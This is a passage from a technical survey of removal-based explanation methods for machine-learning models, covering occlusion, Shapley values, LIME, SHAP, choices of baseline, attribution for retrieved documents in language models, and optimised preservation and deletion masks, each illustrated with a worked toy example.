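φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i removed).

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to some lettering, but the output depended most on the wheel, so the region that most activates a channel need not be the region that matters most to the prediction.

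The method is now called occlusion. Its scores for the toy model are (0, 0, 0.5), so it gives both redundant features a score of zero, as gradient × input did. In an image, a bigger grey square helps only if it happens to hide both redundant parts.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already described this fault in two 2008 methods that ignored one table column at a time. Their example is the expression "1 OR 1", where hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so neither appears to matter. The only solution they saw was to examine every subset of the features.

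### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a problem in cooperative game theory turns the results for all subsets into one score per feature. In the original problem, each coalition S of players could earn an amount v(S), and the players who had all worked together needed a fair way to divide the total. In a prediction, the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

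φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The bracket is the effect of adding i to the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula averages the effect of adding i over all orders.

The toy model has six orders. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the features have the following effects as they enter one by one.

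| Order | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever redundant word comes first gets the whole 1, and each comes first in half of the orders.

Shapley proved that this formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms: completeness (under the name "efficiency"), symmetry, dummy and a form of linearity. Integrated gradients has properties with the same names, yet it divides min(x₁, x₂) differently. The two methods can differ because Shapley's axioms apply to v, which has one number for each subset, while the properties of integrated gradients apply to f, including its values at all points between baseline and input.

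Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the formula to single predictions. They removed a feature by averaging the output over all its possible values, each counted equally. For "1 OR 1", the expected result with both values hidden is ¾. Knowing either value raises it to 1, and knowing the second as well adds nothing. The rise of ¼ is therefore split equally, and each value scores ⅛. They also derived these scores from interactions. Each value contributes ¼ alone, and the pair contributes −¼ because the two values duplicate each other. Splitting that −¼ equally between them again leaves each with ⅛.

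An earlier version of their method trained a new classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 version uses the existing classifier and estimates the full sum from random samples. To take one sample for feature i, the program draws a random order of the features and a random alternative input y. It then builds two hybrid inputs, taking the features before i in that order from x and the features after i from y. The first hybrid takes feature i from x, and the second takes it from y. The sample is the classifier's output for the first hybrid minus its output for the second. The average of many samples approaches the Shapley value.

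Each sample takes two runs of the model, however many features there are. For outputs between 0 and 1, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough, even in the worst case, to keep 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. In the paper's experiments, about 1,000 gave fairly small errors. On a 2010 laptop, explaining a prediction took under a minute for most of the datasets, but more than an hour for one model of heart arrhythmia data with 279 features.

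The scores reflect what a model has learned, whether or not it is right. For example, a decision tree and a random forest, which averages many trees, both classified an animal in a zoo dataset as a bird. Only the animal's feathers counted towards the decision tree's prediction, while having two legs, no teeth and no hair also counted towards the random forest's.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), imitates the model near one input with a linear model simple enough to read:

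1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels called superpixels.
2. Draw random masks. Each mask keeps a random number of components, chosen at random.
3. Delete the removed words, or paint the removed patches grey, and run the model on the result.
4. Give each sample z the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
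5. Select at most K components with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model g to the selected components by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the scores. With 5,000 samples, an explanation took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for Inception, an image network.

The toy model has so few features that we can fit g to all eight masks without selecting any components. With equal weights, each coefficient is 0.5 and the intercept is 0.25. The coefficient of x₁ is 0.5 because min(1, x₁ + x₂) is always 1 when x₁ is present and averages 0.5 when it is absent. The intercept should be 0, the output on the baseline, but no linear model can match an "or" at all four combinations of x₁ and x₂. The fitted model predicts 0.25 instead of 0 at the baseline and 1.75 instead of 1.5 at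 the full input.

The coefficients depend heavily on the mask weights. If each additional removed feature divides a mask's weight by nine, the coefficients become (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) and the intercept becomes 0.81. This model is more accurate close to the input, where it predicts 1.51, but the redundant words almost disappear from the explanation. Whether LIME detects redundancy therefore depends partly on σ, and the method has no rule for how local an explanation should be.

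To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words were important. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. A method that removed words one by one did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often changed nothing. The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues, which uses a second classifier, also had low recall.

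LIME also exposed a bad classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but for one post the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and afterwards only 3 did. This result is evidence that the explanations were useful more than that they were faithful, although the classifier did use the snow they highlighted.

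LIME cannot explain some model behaviour because of the components it uses. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of superpixels can explain why.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought LIME and the Shapley value together. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already extended Štrumbelj's method in this direction. Lundberg and Lee noted that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three Shapley-based methods all explain a prediction with the same kind of model,

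g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires g to equal f(x) when every feature is present. Missingness gives a score of zero to features that are absent from the input to begin with. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same for every set of other features, its score must not fall. Once we have decided how to remove features, only the Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee called the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

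They also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. A mask S that keeps |S| of the d features gets

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of masks that keep |S| features. For the empty and the full mask the weight is infinite, so the fit must be exact there. This fixes the intercept at the baseline output and makes the scores complete. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has only 0.0014. LIME's weights, in contrast, favour only masks close to the full input.

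In the toy model, the remaining six masks each have weight ⅓. The coefficients are again 0.5 each, but the intercept is now 0. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that other weights turn the same regression into other known scores. The table applies these weights, and the narrow LIME weights from above, to the toy model.

| Masks that count in the regression | Resulting score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Intercept |
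|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input and masks that remove one feature | Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All, with the weight divided by 9 for each removed feature | LIME with a narrow kernel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| All, equally | Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All, with SHAP's weights | Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline and masks that keep one feature | Effect of each feature alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

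The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, whereas the Shapley value averages it over orders of the features. The two agree in this example, but they would differ if the review contained a third word with the same effect as "dreadful" and "awful". Each word would then have an effect only when the other two were absent, which is the case in a quarter of the subsets, so each Banzhaf value would be ¼ and the three would add up to ¾. Each word comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value would be ⅓ and the three would add up to 1.

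In practice, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of masks. Each run of the model helps estimate every feature's score, and in Lundberg and Lee's tests the method needed fewer runs than Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling to reach similar accuracy. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in two short stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone but 2 with both. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The participants knew exactly how the score worked, so the study supports the Shapley value as a rule that people find fair, but it provides little evidence about how well a sampled estimate describes a large network.

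Decision trees don't require sampling, because Tree SHAP, a later algorithm by Lundberg and others, computes the values exactly in polynomial time. As Covert and colleagues describe it, whenever the tree tests an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages their predictions in proportion to how many data points took each. A leaf's weight is therefore a product with one factor for each feature tested on the way down, and each factor depends only on whether that feature is present, so the algorithm can add up all subsets of the same size together instead of listing them. The values are exact only for this way of averaging over absent features, and researchers disagree about which way is right.

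### What values should absent features take?

The toy calculations used a single baseline. SHAP averages over many possible values of the absent features, and there are two main ways to choose them. The interventional method draws them from the data without regard to the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional method draws them only from cases that match the features that are present:

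v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and interventional averages agree only if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the interventional one, because conditional averages are hard to compute.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. In their example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so x₂ has no effect on its output. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For instance, x₁ could record whether a loan applicant has a high income and x₂ whether the applicant owns a home, in a town where everyone with a high income owns a home and no one else does. The input to explain is (1, 1).

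| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional values are ¼ each, because learning x₂ reveals x₁. The conditional method thus credits x₂ even though the model f ignores it. This does not formally violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v and the conditional v depends on x₂, but a user cares whether f depends on x₂.

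Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the average should not be conditional. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how income and home ownership affect each other in the world. To find the effect of one input, we set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, which breaks its correlation with them.

The argument for the conditional method is that the interventional method runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (0, 1) when it computes v for x₂ alone. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the scores can depend on such inputs. Because x₁ − x₂ is zero throughout the data, adding any multiple of it to the model changes no real prediction. For instance, the model x₁ + 10·(x₁ − x₂) gives every actual applicant the same prediction as the model x₁. But its interventional scores at (1,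 1) are 5.5 and −5, compared with ½ and 0 for the model x₁. The conditional scores are ¼ each for both models.

Training does not control what a neural network does with inputs unlike its training data, so a model like that could arise by accident. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" when many random pixels are black. Its behaviour on such pictures could strongly affect the explanation for an ordinary picture of a dog. Behaviour on unrealistic inputs can also be used to deceive. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that use only sensitive features such as race to make predictions about real people, yet whose interventional Shapley values give those features no credit.

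Frye and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the data points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. A model detected the outliers perfectly, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. The interventional method failed for a quarter of the outliers when noise was lowest and two thirds when it was highest, partly because mixing values from different points created new outliers. The conditional method failed far less often.

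The experiment helped the conditional method in two ways. Frye and colleagues had generated the data, so they could compute conditional averages exactly. They also judged the scores by what made a point unusual in the data, rather than by which inputs the model read. With real data, the averages have to be estimated. Frye and colleagues proposed using either a generative model that fills in the absent features or a second network that predicts v(S) directly. Either approach adds errors to the scores.

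Another of their results can support either side. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from which of ten other drugs they had used. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The first forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data, agreed with this measure. These scores therefore show which features carry information about LSD use. But if a model predicts perfectly, the conditional v(S) is the probability of the answer given the features in S, so the scores describe the data and reveal nothing about how the model works.

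Covert and colleagues favour the conditional method for a different reason. If v(S) is interpreted as the model's estimate of the answer given only the features in S, then the laws of probability require averaging the full model's output over the conditional distribution. The interventional method violates these laws unless the features are independent. This argument depends on wanting v(S) to be such an estimate, whereas Janzing and colleagues want it to be the result of an intervention.

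I don't expect a proof to settle this, because the two methods measure different things. An engineer who wants to know which columns the model uses should get 0 for home ownership. A regulator who wants to know whether decisions track home ownership, directly or through a stand-in, needs a nonzero score. Conditional scores are still ambiguous for the regulator, because a score of ¼ for each column doesn't show which one the model uses.

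*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores that can also credit a feature for its indirect effect through other features. In the loan example, home ownership would get ¼ if it caused high income, and 0 if income caused home ownership or something else caused both. Computing these scores requires knowledge of causes in the world, which Janzing and colleagues designed their method to do without.

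### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues found that 26 published methods differ in only three ways: how they remove features, which output they analyse, and how they summarise the results. These choices can be combined freely, and the researchers built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. The methods in this table all analyse the prediction for a single input.

| Method | What replaces absent features | Summary |
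|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A grey square | Drop when one part is missing |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko | All possible values, equally likely | Shapley value |
| LIME for images | Grey patches | Weighted linear fit |
| LIME for tables | Random values that differ from the original | Weighted linear fit |
| Kernel SHAP | Values from the data, regardless of the features present | Shapley value |
| SHAP as defined | Values from the data that fit the features present | Shapley value |
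| Tree SHAP | Both branches of the tree, in proportion to the data | Shapley value |

The table helps explain why two methods disagree. If Kernel SHAP and LIME rank a loan applicant's features differently, the cause may be the replacement values, the weights in the regression, or both, and changing one at a time will show which. LIME for tabular data does not remove features completely. It replaces a category with a different one, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

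One variant of SHAP scores each feature by its effect on the model's error, measured against a known answer, instead of its effect on the prediction. If a symptom raises the predicted probability of flu for a patient who doesn't have flu, it gets a positive score for the prediction and a negative one for accuracy. A method can also return a set of features instead of a list of scores, so preserving and deletion masks belong to the same family.

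### Prompts and retrieved documents

Language models accept text of any length, so a user can delete a sentence or document from a prompt without replacing it. This makes removal a natural way to find out which parts of a prompt an answer came from. But each subset still requires a call to a large model, which is practical for five retrieved documents, with 32 subsets, but not for twenty sentences, with over a million.

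ContextCite (2024) applies LIME's idea to the text in a language model's context. It deletes random parts of the context, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared it with nine other methods, using 64 deletions for each claim, to find out whether a cited claim came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory of its training data.

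To find the right answers, they looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false value, the model had used the passages, and if it kept the original, the model had relied on memory. Among the cases this test could decide, memory accounted for 1.2% of claims in the smallest of six models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

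Removal-based scores were poor at distinguishing claims from memory from claims based on the passages. Leaving out one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, so guessing gives 0.5. ContextCite also separated the two kinds of claim only weakly. The best approach compared the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the whole context, and its AUROC averaged 0.79.

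Redundancy explains much of the difficulty. If two passages give the same date, deleting either one changes little, just as with "dreadful" and "awful". Deleting random sets of passages can reveal this, but the model may also have memorized the date, and no edit to the prompt can remove that memory. Its answer may then stay the same when every passage is deleted, even if it used them when they were present. Abbas and colleagues therefore conclude that their best signal measures what the model had memorized rather than what it used.

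Scores for pairs of passages would at least show the overlap between them, as the interaction of −¼ did for "1 OR 1". SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, search for such joint effects in long inputs. They need fewer model calls because they assume that only a few of these effects are large.

The replacement test avoids the problem of redundancy by changing every copy of a fact at once, but its results depend on which replacement is used. Qwen2.5-7B relied on what it had learned in training more often when the false date was less plausible. The share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, often detected the edit. In about a quarter of its records, the answer included both the planted and original dates and a note that the source seemed to be wrong.

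## 2017 to 2019: Masks optimised for one input

The removal methods above choose their masks in advance or at random. If the model is differentiable, gradient descent can instead search for a single preservation or deletion mask. Anyone can check the result by applying the mask and rerunning the model.

### Preservation and deletion

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced this search for image classifiers. Their soft mask m in effect blends the photograph with a blurred copy. Pixels stay sharp where m is 1 and are heavily blurred, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, where m is 0. They also tried replacing pixels with a constant colour or random noise, but mostly used blur, which looks more like something a camera could produce.

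Let m⊙x be the masked input and ‖m‖₁ the sum of the mask's values. The preservation objective looks for a small region that keeps the class score high, by minimising

λ‖m‖₁ − f(m⊙x).

The deletion objective looks for a small region whose removal makes the score collapse, by minimising

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(m⊙x).

In both, λ is the price of including one more pixel in the region.

This search is closely related to gradient × input. If the baseline is zero, the derivative of f(m⊙x) with respect to mᵢ at the intact image is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. The first step therefore uses the same information as gradient × input, but later steps use derivatives at partly masked images, where the output may no longer be flat.

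Fong and Vedaldi mostly used the deletion objective, with the following procedure for the image classifier GoogLeNet:

1. Start with a mask of 28×28 values that blurs a circle in the centre of the image, just large enough to remove 99% of the class score.
2. Enlarge the mask eightfold to the size of the image, and smooth it.
3. Shift the image against the mask by a random distance of up to three pixels, apply the blur, and run the network.
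4. Add the class probability to penalties for the size and roughness of the mask, and compute the derivative of the total with respect to the 784 mask values.
5. Update the mask with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, and repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in all.

### Artefacts

Several of these steps are there because optimising the plain objective tends to produce masks that fool the network. A mask with one free value per pixel has about 50,000 values to adjust, and researchers already knew that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the optimised mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the image. In another, the mask left a pole in place and added sharp marks to the sky. Both masks satisfy the objective because they lower the score while changing little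 of the image. But they show a weakness of the network on strange images, while Fong and Vedaldi wanted to know what the network relies on in ordinary images.

They used three countermeasures. The first is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the cubed differences between neighbouring mask values, so a mask with many abrupt changes gets a large penalty. The second is the mask's low resolution, which rules out fine patterns. The third is the random shift, which defeats patterns that work only when aligned exactly with certain pixels. Blur also helps, since constant colours and noise create sharp edges more easily.

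To test whether the remaining masks still depended on such tricks, they simplified masks for 5,000 images into black-and-white shapes and applied them with all three kinds of replacement. The class probability fell quickly each time, although the search had used only blur. In a second test, they drew the tightest box around each method's highlighted region and blurred everything inside it. Their masks needed the smallest boxes on average to suppress the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%.

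Some masks revealed unexpected associations. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the two objects separately by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. The training pictures for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the predicted probability of the truck label from 0.717 to 0.850.

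Fong and Vedaldi's masks did less well at locating objects. The "pointing game" counts how often the highest-scoring point lies on the object. On a set of everyday scenes, the masks succeeded in 37.5% of cases, compared with 44.5% for occlusion and 27.9% for always choosing the centre. Fong and Vedaldi had expected this, because the smallest region that matters to a prediction may be a small part of the object or something next to it, such as a spoon.

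### Masks for the toy model

With a baseline of zero, the preservation objective for the film-review model is

λ(m₁ + m₂ + m₃) − min(1, m₁ + m₂) − 0.5·m₃.

The milder complaint, x₃, adds 0.5 to the output but incurs a penalty of λ, so keeping it improves the objective only if λ is below 0.5. The redundant words "dreadful" and "awful" add 1 per unit of mask until m₁ + m₂ reaches 1, and nothing after that.

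| λ | Optimal masks | Output kept |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | m₁ + m₂ = 1 and m₃ = 1 | 1.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | m₁ + m₂ = 1 and m₃ = 0 | 1 |
| Above 1 | all values 0 | 0 |

The explanation therefore depends on λ, which describes the user's preferences rather than the model. The explanation includes the milder complaint if the user sets λ to 0.4, but not if they set it to 0.6.

Even for a fixed λ, the optimal mask is not unique. When λ is below 0.5, the masks (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (½, ½, 1) all have the same cost, 2λ − 1.5. The mask that gradient descent finds depends on where it starts. From the all-ones mask, the output doesn't respond to small changes in m₁ or m₂, so the penalty lowers both at the same rate. Once their sum drops below 1, the output starts to fall, which pushes them back up. The search settles at (½, ½, 1), but if it starts from (1, 0.8, 1), it ends at (0.6, 0.4,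 1).

The half-and-half mask is a poor preserving mask, though it resembles the Shapley values of the two words. It suggests that the model needs both words when either is enough, and it relies on the model's output for a review containing half of each word, which no real review does. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) describe a similar problem with images, where dimming the whole picture can often satisfy a penalty on the sum of the mask. They generate masks with a trained network and penalise the distance between the distribution of mask values and a target distribution concentrated near 0 and 1.

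Deletion has a different problem, which is that gradient descent can miss the best mask. For λ below 0.5, the best deletion mask removes all three words, giving an objective value of 3λ. Starting from the intact review, gradient descent removes only x₃ and stops at a value of λ + 1, because removing a little of "dreadful" or "awful" adds to the penalty without lowering the output. A search that starts with all three words removed finds the better mask. This is one advantage of starting with a blurred circle that already suppresses the score, as Fong and Vedaldi did.

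### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, set out to remove the dependence on λ. The earlier objective adds up an output, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit, so masks made with different weights are hard to compare. Their alternative is to fix the area. Among all sufficiently smooth masks that keep a fraction a of the image, they look for the mask m_a that gives the highest output. They then define the smallest sufficient area,

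a* = min{a : f(m_a⊙x) ≥ f₀},

where f₀ is usually the output on the intact image. In the toy model, the best mask that keeps one word out of three keeps "dreadful" or "awful" and gives an output of 1. The best mask that keeps two adds the milder complaint and restores the full 1.5, so a* is ⅔.

To hold the area fixed during gradient descent, Fong and colleagues sort the n mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list of (1 − a)·n zeros followed by a·n ones. The area loss is the sum of the squared differences. For the toy model with a = ⅔, the target list is (0, 1, 1). The mask (1, 0, 1) matches it once sorted, so its loss is 0, while the half-and-half mask has a loss of ½. The loss therefore both controls the area and pushes values towards 0 or 1. They give the loss as large a weight as the computation tolerates, so it works almost like a strict constraint and the exact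 weight matters little. However, the loss doesn't determine which of the two redundant words to keep.

The masks also have to be smooth without becoming grey. Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, which lowers peaks. With weights in the ratio 1:2:1, it turns the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). Fong and colleagues use max-convolution, which spreads each value to its neighbours with decreasing strength and keeps the largest value that reaches each position. With strengths of ½, 1 and ½, the same row becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The peak stays at 1, and the mask can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the chosen strengths do. They use a soft version of the maximum because a true maximum passes a derivative to only one position.

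Calling a mask extremal implies that no smaller mask in the family reaches the same output. This holds only if the search found the best mask for each area, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. The image experiments also tried only six areas, from 5% to 80%, so a* is a coarse estimate.

The main finding was that evidence usually accumulates. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the output never fell as the area grew towards a*. For a picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole, which suggests that some of the rest counted against the class. Small masks also showed which parts came first, such as an elephant's tusk or the fretboard of a banjo.

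The pointing game measures plausibility more than faithfulness. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, extremal masks scored 88.0% with the network VGG16, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 69.6% for always choosing the centre. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM led by 90.4% to 88.9%, and it also led with both networks on the harder COCO photographs.

Fong and colleagues applied the same search to a hidden layer. For a 528-channel layer of GoogLeNet, the mask has one value per channel and multiplies that channel's activations at every position in the image, so a masked channel is set to zero. In their example, 25 channels were enough to restore the original class score. Channel numbers are hard to interpret, so they also generated images that excite only the kept channels and compared these with images that excite the whole layer. They then averaged the masks over all images of a class and found channels that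 seemed specific to that class.

### Masks as compression

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, define relevance with an idea from data compression, where a shorter description of a signal usually means a less accurate copy. They keep a set S of features and draw the rest at random from a reference distribution, which gives a random input y. The distortion is half the expected squared change in the output:

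D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²].

The rate is the number of features kept. The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the smallest rate for which the distortion can be at most ε.

In the toy model, suppose each missing word is present or absent with equal probability. The distortions are then as follows.

| Features kept | Distortion |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃ | 0 |
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 0.0625 |
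| x₃ alone | 0.125 |
| none | 0.25 |

So R(ε) is 2 when ε is below 0.0625, 1 when ε is at least 0.0625 but below 0.25, and 0 when ε is 0.25 or more. The whole curve is more informative than a single mask because it shows what each λ or area would have selected.

Unlike the preservation objective, which relies on one replacement, this definition averages over many. It also penalises any change in the output, whereas the preservation objective rewards a higher score without limit. The porcupine region that scored higher than the full picture would therefore count as distorted.

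Macdonald and colleagues also prove that small relevant sets are hard to find. For a network that computes a yes-or-no function of binary features, they ask whether holding k or fewer features fixed can preserve the answer with at least a given probability. For probabilities from ½ up to but not including 1, this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. Even approximating the smallest set is hard in the worst case. Keeping all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1.

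The proof of the second result builds a function that returns "yes" if a first group of features solves a given logic puzzle or if every feature in a very long block equals 1. It always returns "yes" on the all-ones input. If the puzzle has a solution, fixing a small set of features is enough to make "yes" likely. If it has none, the set must be about as large as the long block. An algorithm that estimated the size of the smallest set even roughly could therefore be used to decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem. This means that a mask found by gradient descent comes with no general guarantee of being close to the smallest, though the proof concerns specially constructed functions and doesn't show that small sets are hard to find for ordinary photographs.

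Macdonald and colleagues' practical method uses a soft mask s and minimises D(s) + λ‖s‖₁, which again includes λ. It estimates the mean and variance of the output by passing approximate means and variances through the network layer by layer, instead of sampling many replacements. They tested it by starting from random pixels and restoring the image's real pixels in order of relevance. Its distortion fell fastest at first on both handwritten digits and small photographs. However, this test closely matches what the method optimises, and other methods did better on the photographs after more of the image had been restored. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a later extension, CartoonX, which applies the framework to image representations other than pixels.

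### Scores in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mask a hidden layer with noise. Each activation r in the layer becomes

z = m·r + (1 − m)·ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance that this activation has across the data. A value of m = 1 passes the activation on unchanged, and m = 0 replaces it completely. The method minimises the classification loss plus β times the amount of information that gets through the noise.

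They measure this information in bits, by comparing the distribution of z for this image with the distribution of pure noise. If m is ½, an activation one standard deviation from its mean transmits about 0.64 bits and one three standard deviations away transmits about 2.1, so keeping unusual activations takes more bits. They add the bits over all channels at each position to get a map, then enlarge it to the size of the image.

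The calculation wrongly treats activations as independent, but this can only overestimate the information. If a region scores zero bits, the network can therefore make its prediction without information from that region. Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. The guarantee also applies to positions in the hidden layer rather than to pixels. A pixel affects neighbouring positions too, so information from it may still get through when its corresponding position scores zero.

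The search takes only ten steps, each using ten copies of the image under different noise. It starts with m at about 0.993, so almost everything passes through. Without smoothing, the mask developed a grid pattern because some layers skip positions at regular intervals.

Schulz and colleagues tested how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside the box around the object. With ResNet-50, the share was 0.62 for their method, 0.47 for the next-best method and 0.17 for random scores. They also removed image tiles in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves of class probability. Their method had a much smaller lead on this test, scoring 0.573 with small tiles against 0.565 for the best other method. The method may discard evidence when an image contains several copies of the same object, like the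 redundant words in the toy model. A second version trains a network to predict the mask for a new image in one pass.

### Preserving and deleting at once

One way to keep both redundant words is to combine the two objectives, rewarding a mask when the kept region gives a high score and everything outside it gives a low one. Fong and colleagues had already used such a hybrid for some of their extremal masks. In the toy model, the combined reward is f(m⊙x) − f((1 − m)⊙x). The mask (1, 0, 1) has a reward of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, because "awful" is still outside it, while (1, 1, 1) has a reward of 1.5. For any λ below 1, the only optimal mask keeps all three words.

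Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, built the method MaRC on this combination and extended it to text. For text, they replace masked words with the padding symbol that language models learn to ignore. To highlight whole phrases instead of isolated words, they give each word i a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and compute the mask value of word j as

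mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)²/σᵢ)),

where the sigmoid function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A word with a large width pulls its neighbours' mask values along with its own. A penalty favours large widths but doesn't enforce them, so a mask can still have a sharp edge where the model's output calls for one.

They tested MaRC on BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. People had marked the passages that supported each label, and a passage picked out by a method counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a marked one. Plausibility scores were low. MaRC had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.163, and the next-best method, occlusion, scored 0.125.

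To measure faithfulness, Brinner and Zarrieß removed between 5% and 95% of the words, starting with the most important, and averaged the drop in the probability of the correct label. The average drop was 0.518 for MaRC and 0.728 for sampled Shapley values, so producing readable phrases made MaRC less faithful. Without the deletion half of the objective, MaRC's average drop fell to 0.304, as we would expect from the toy model.

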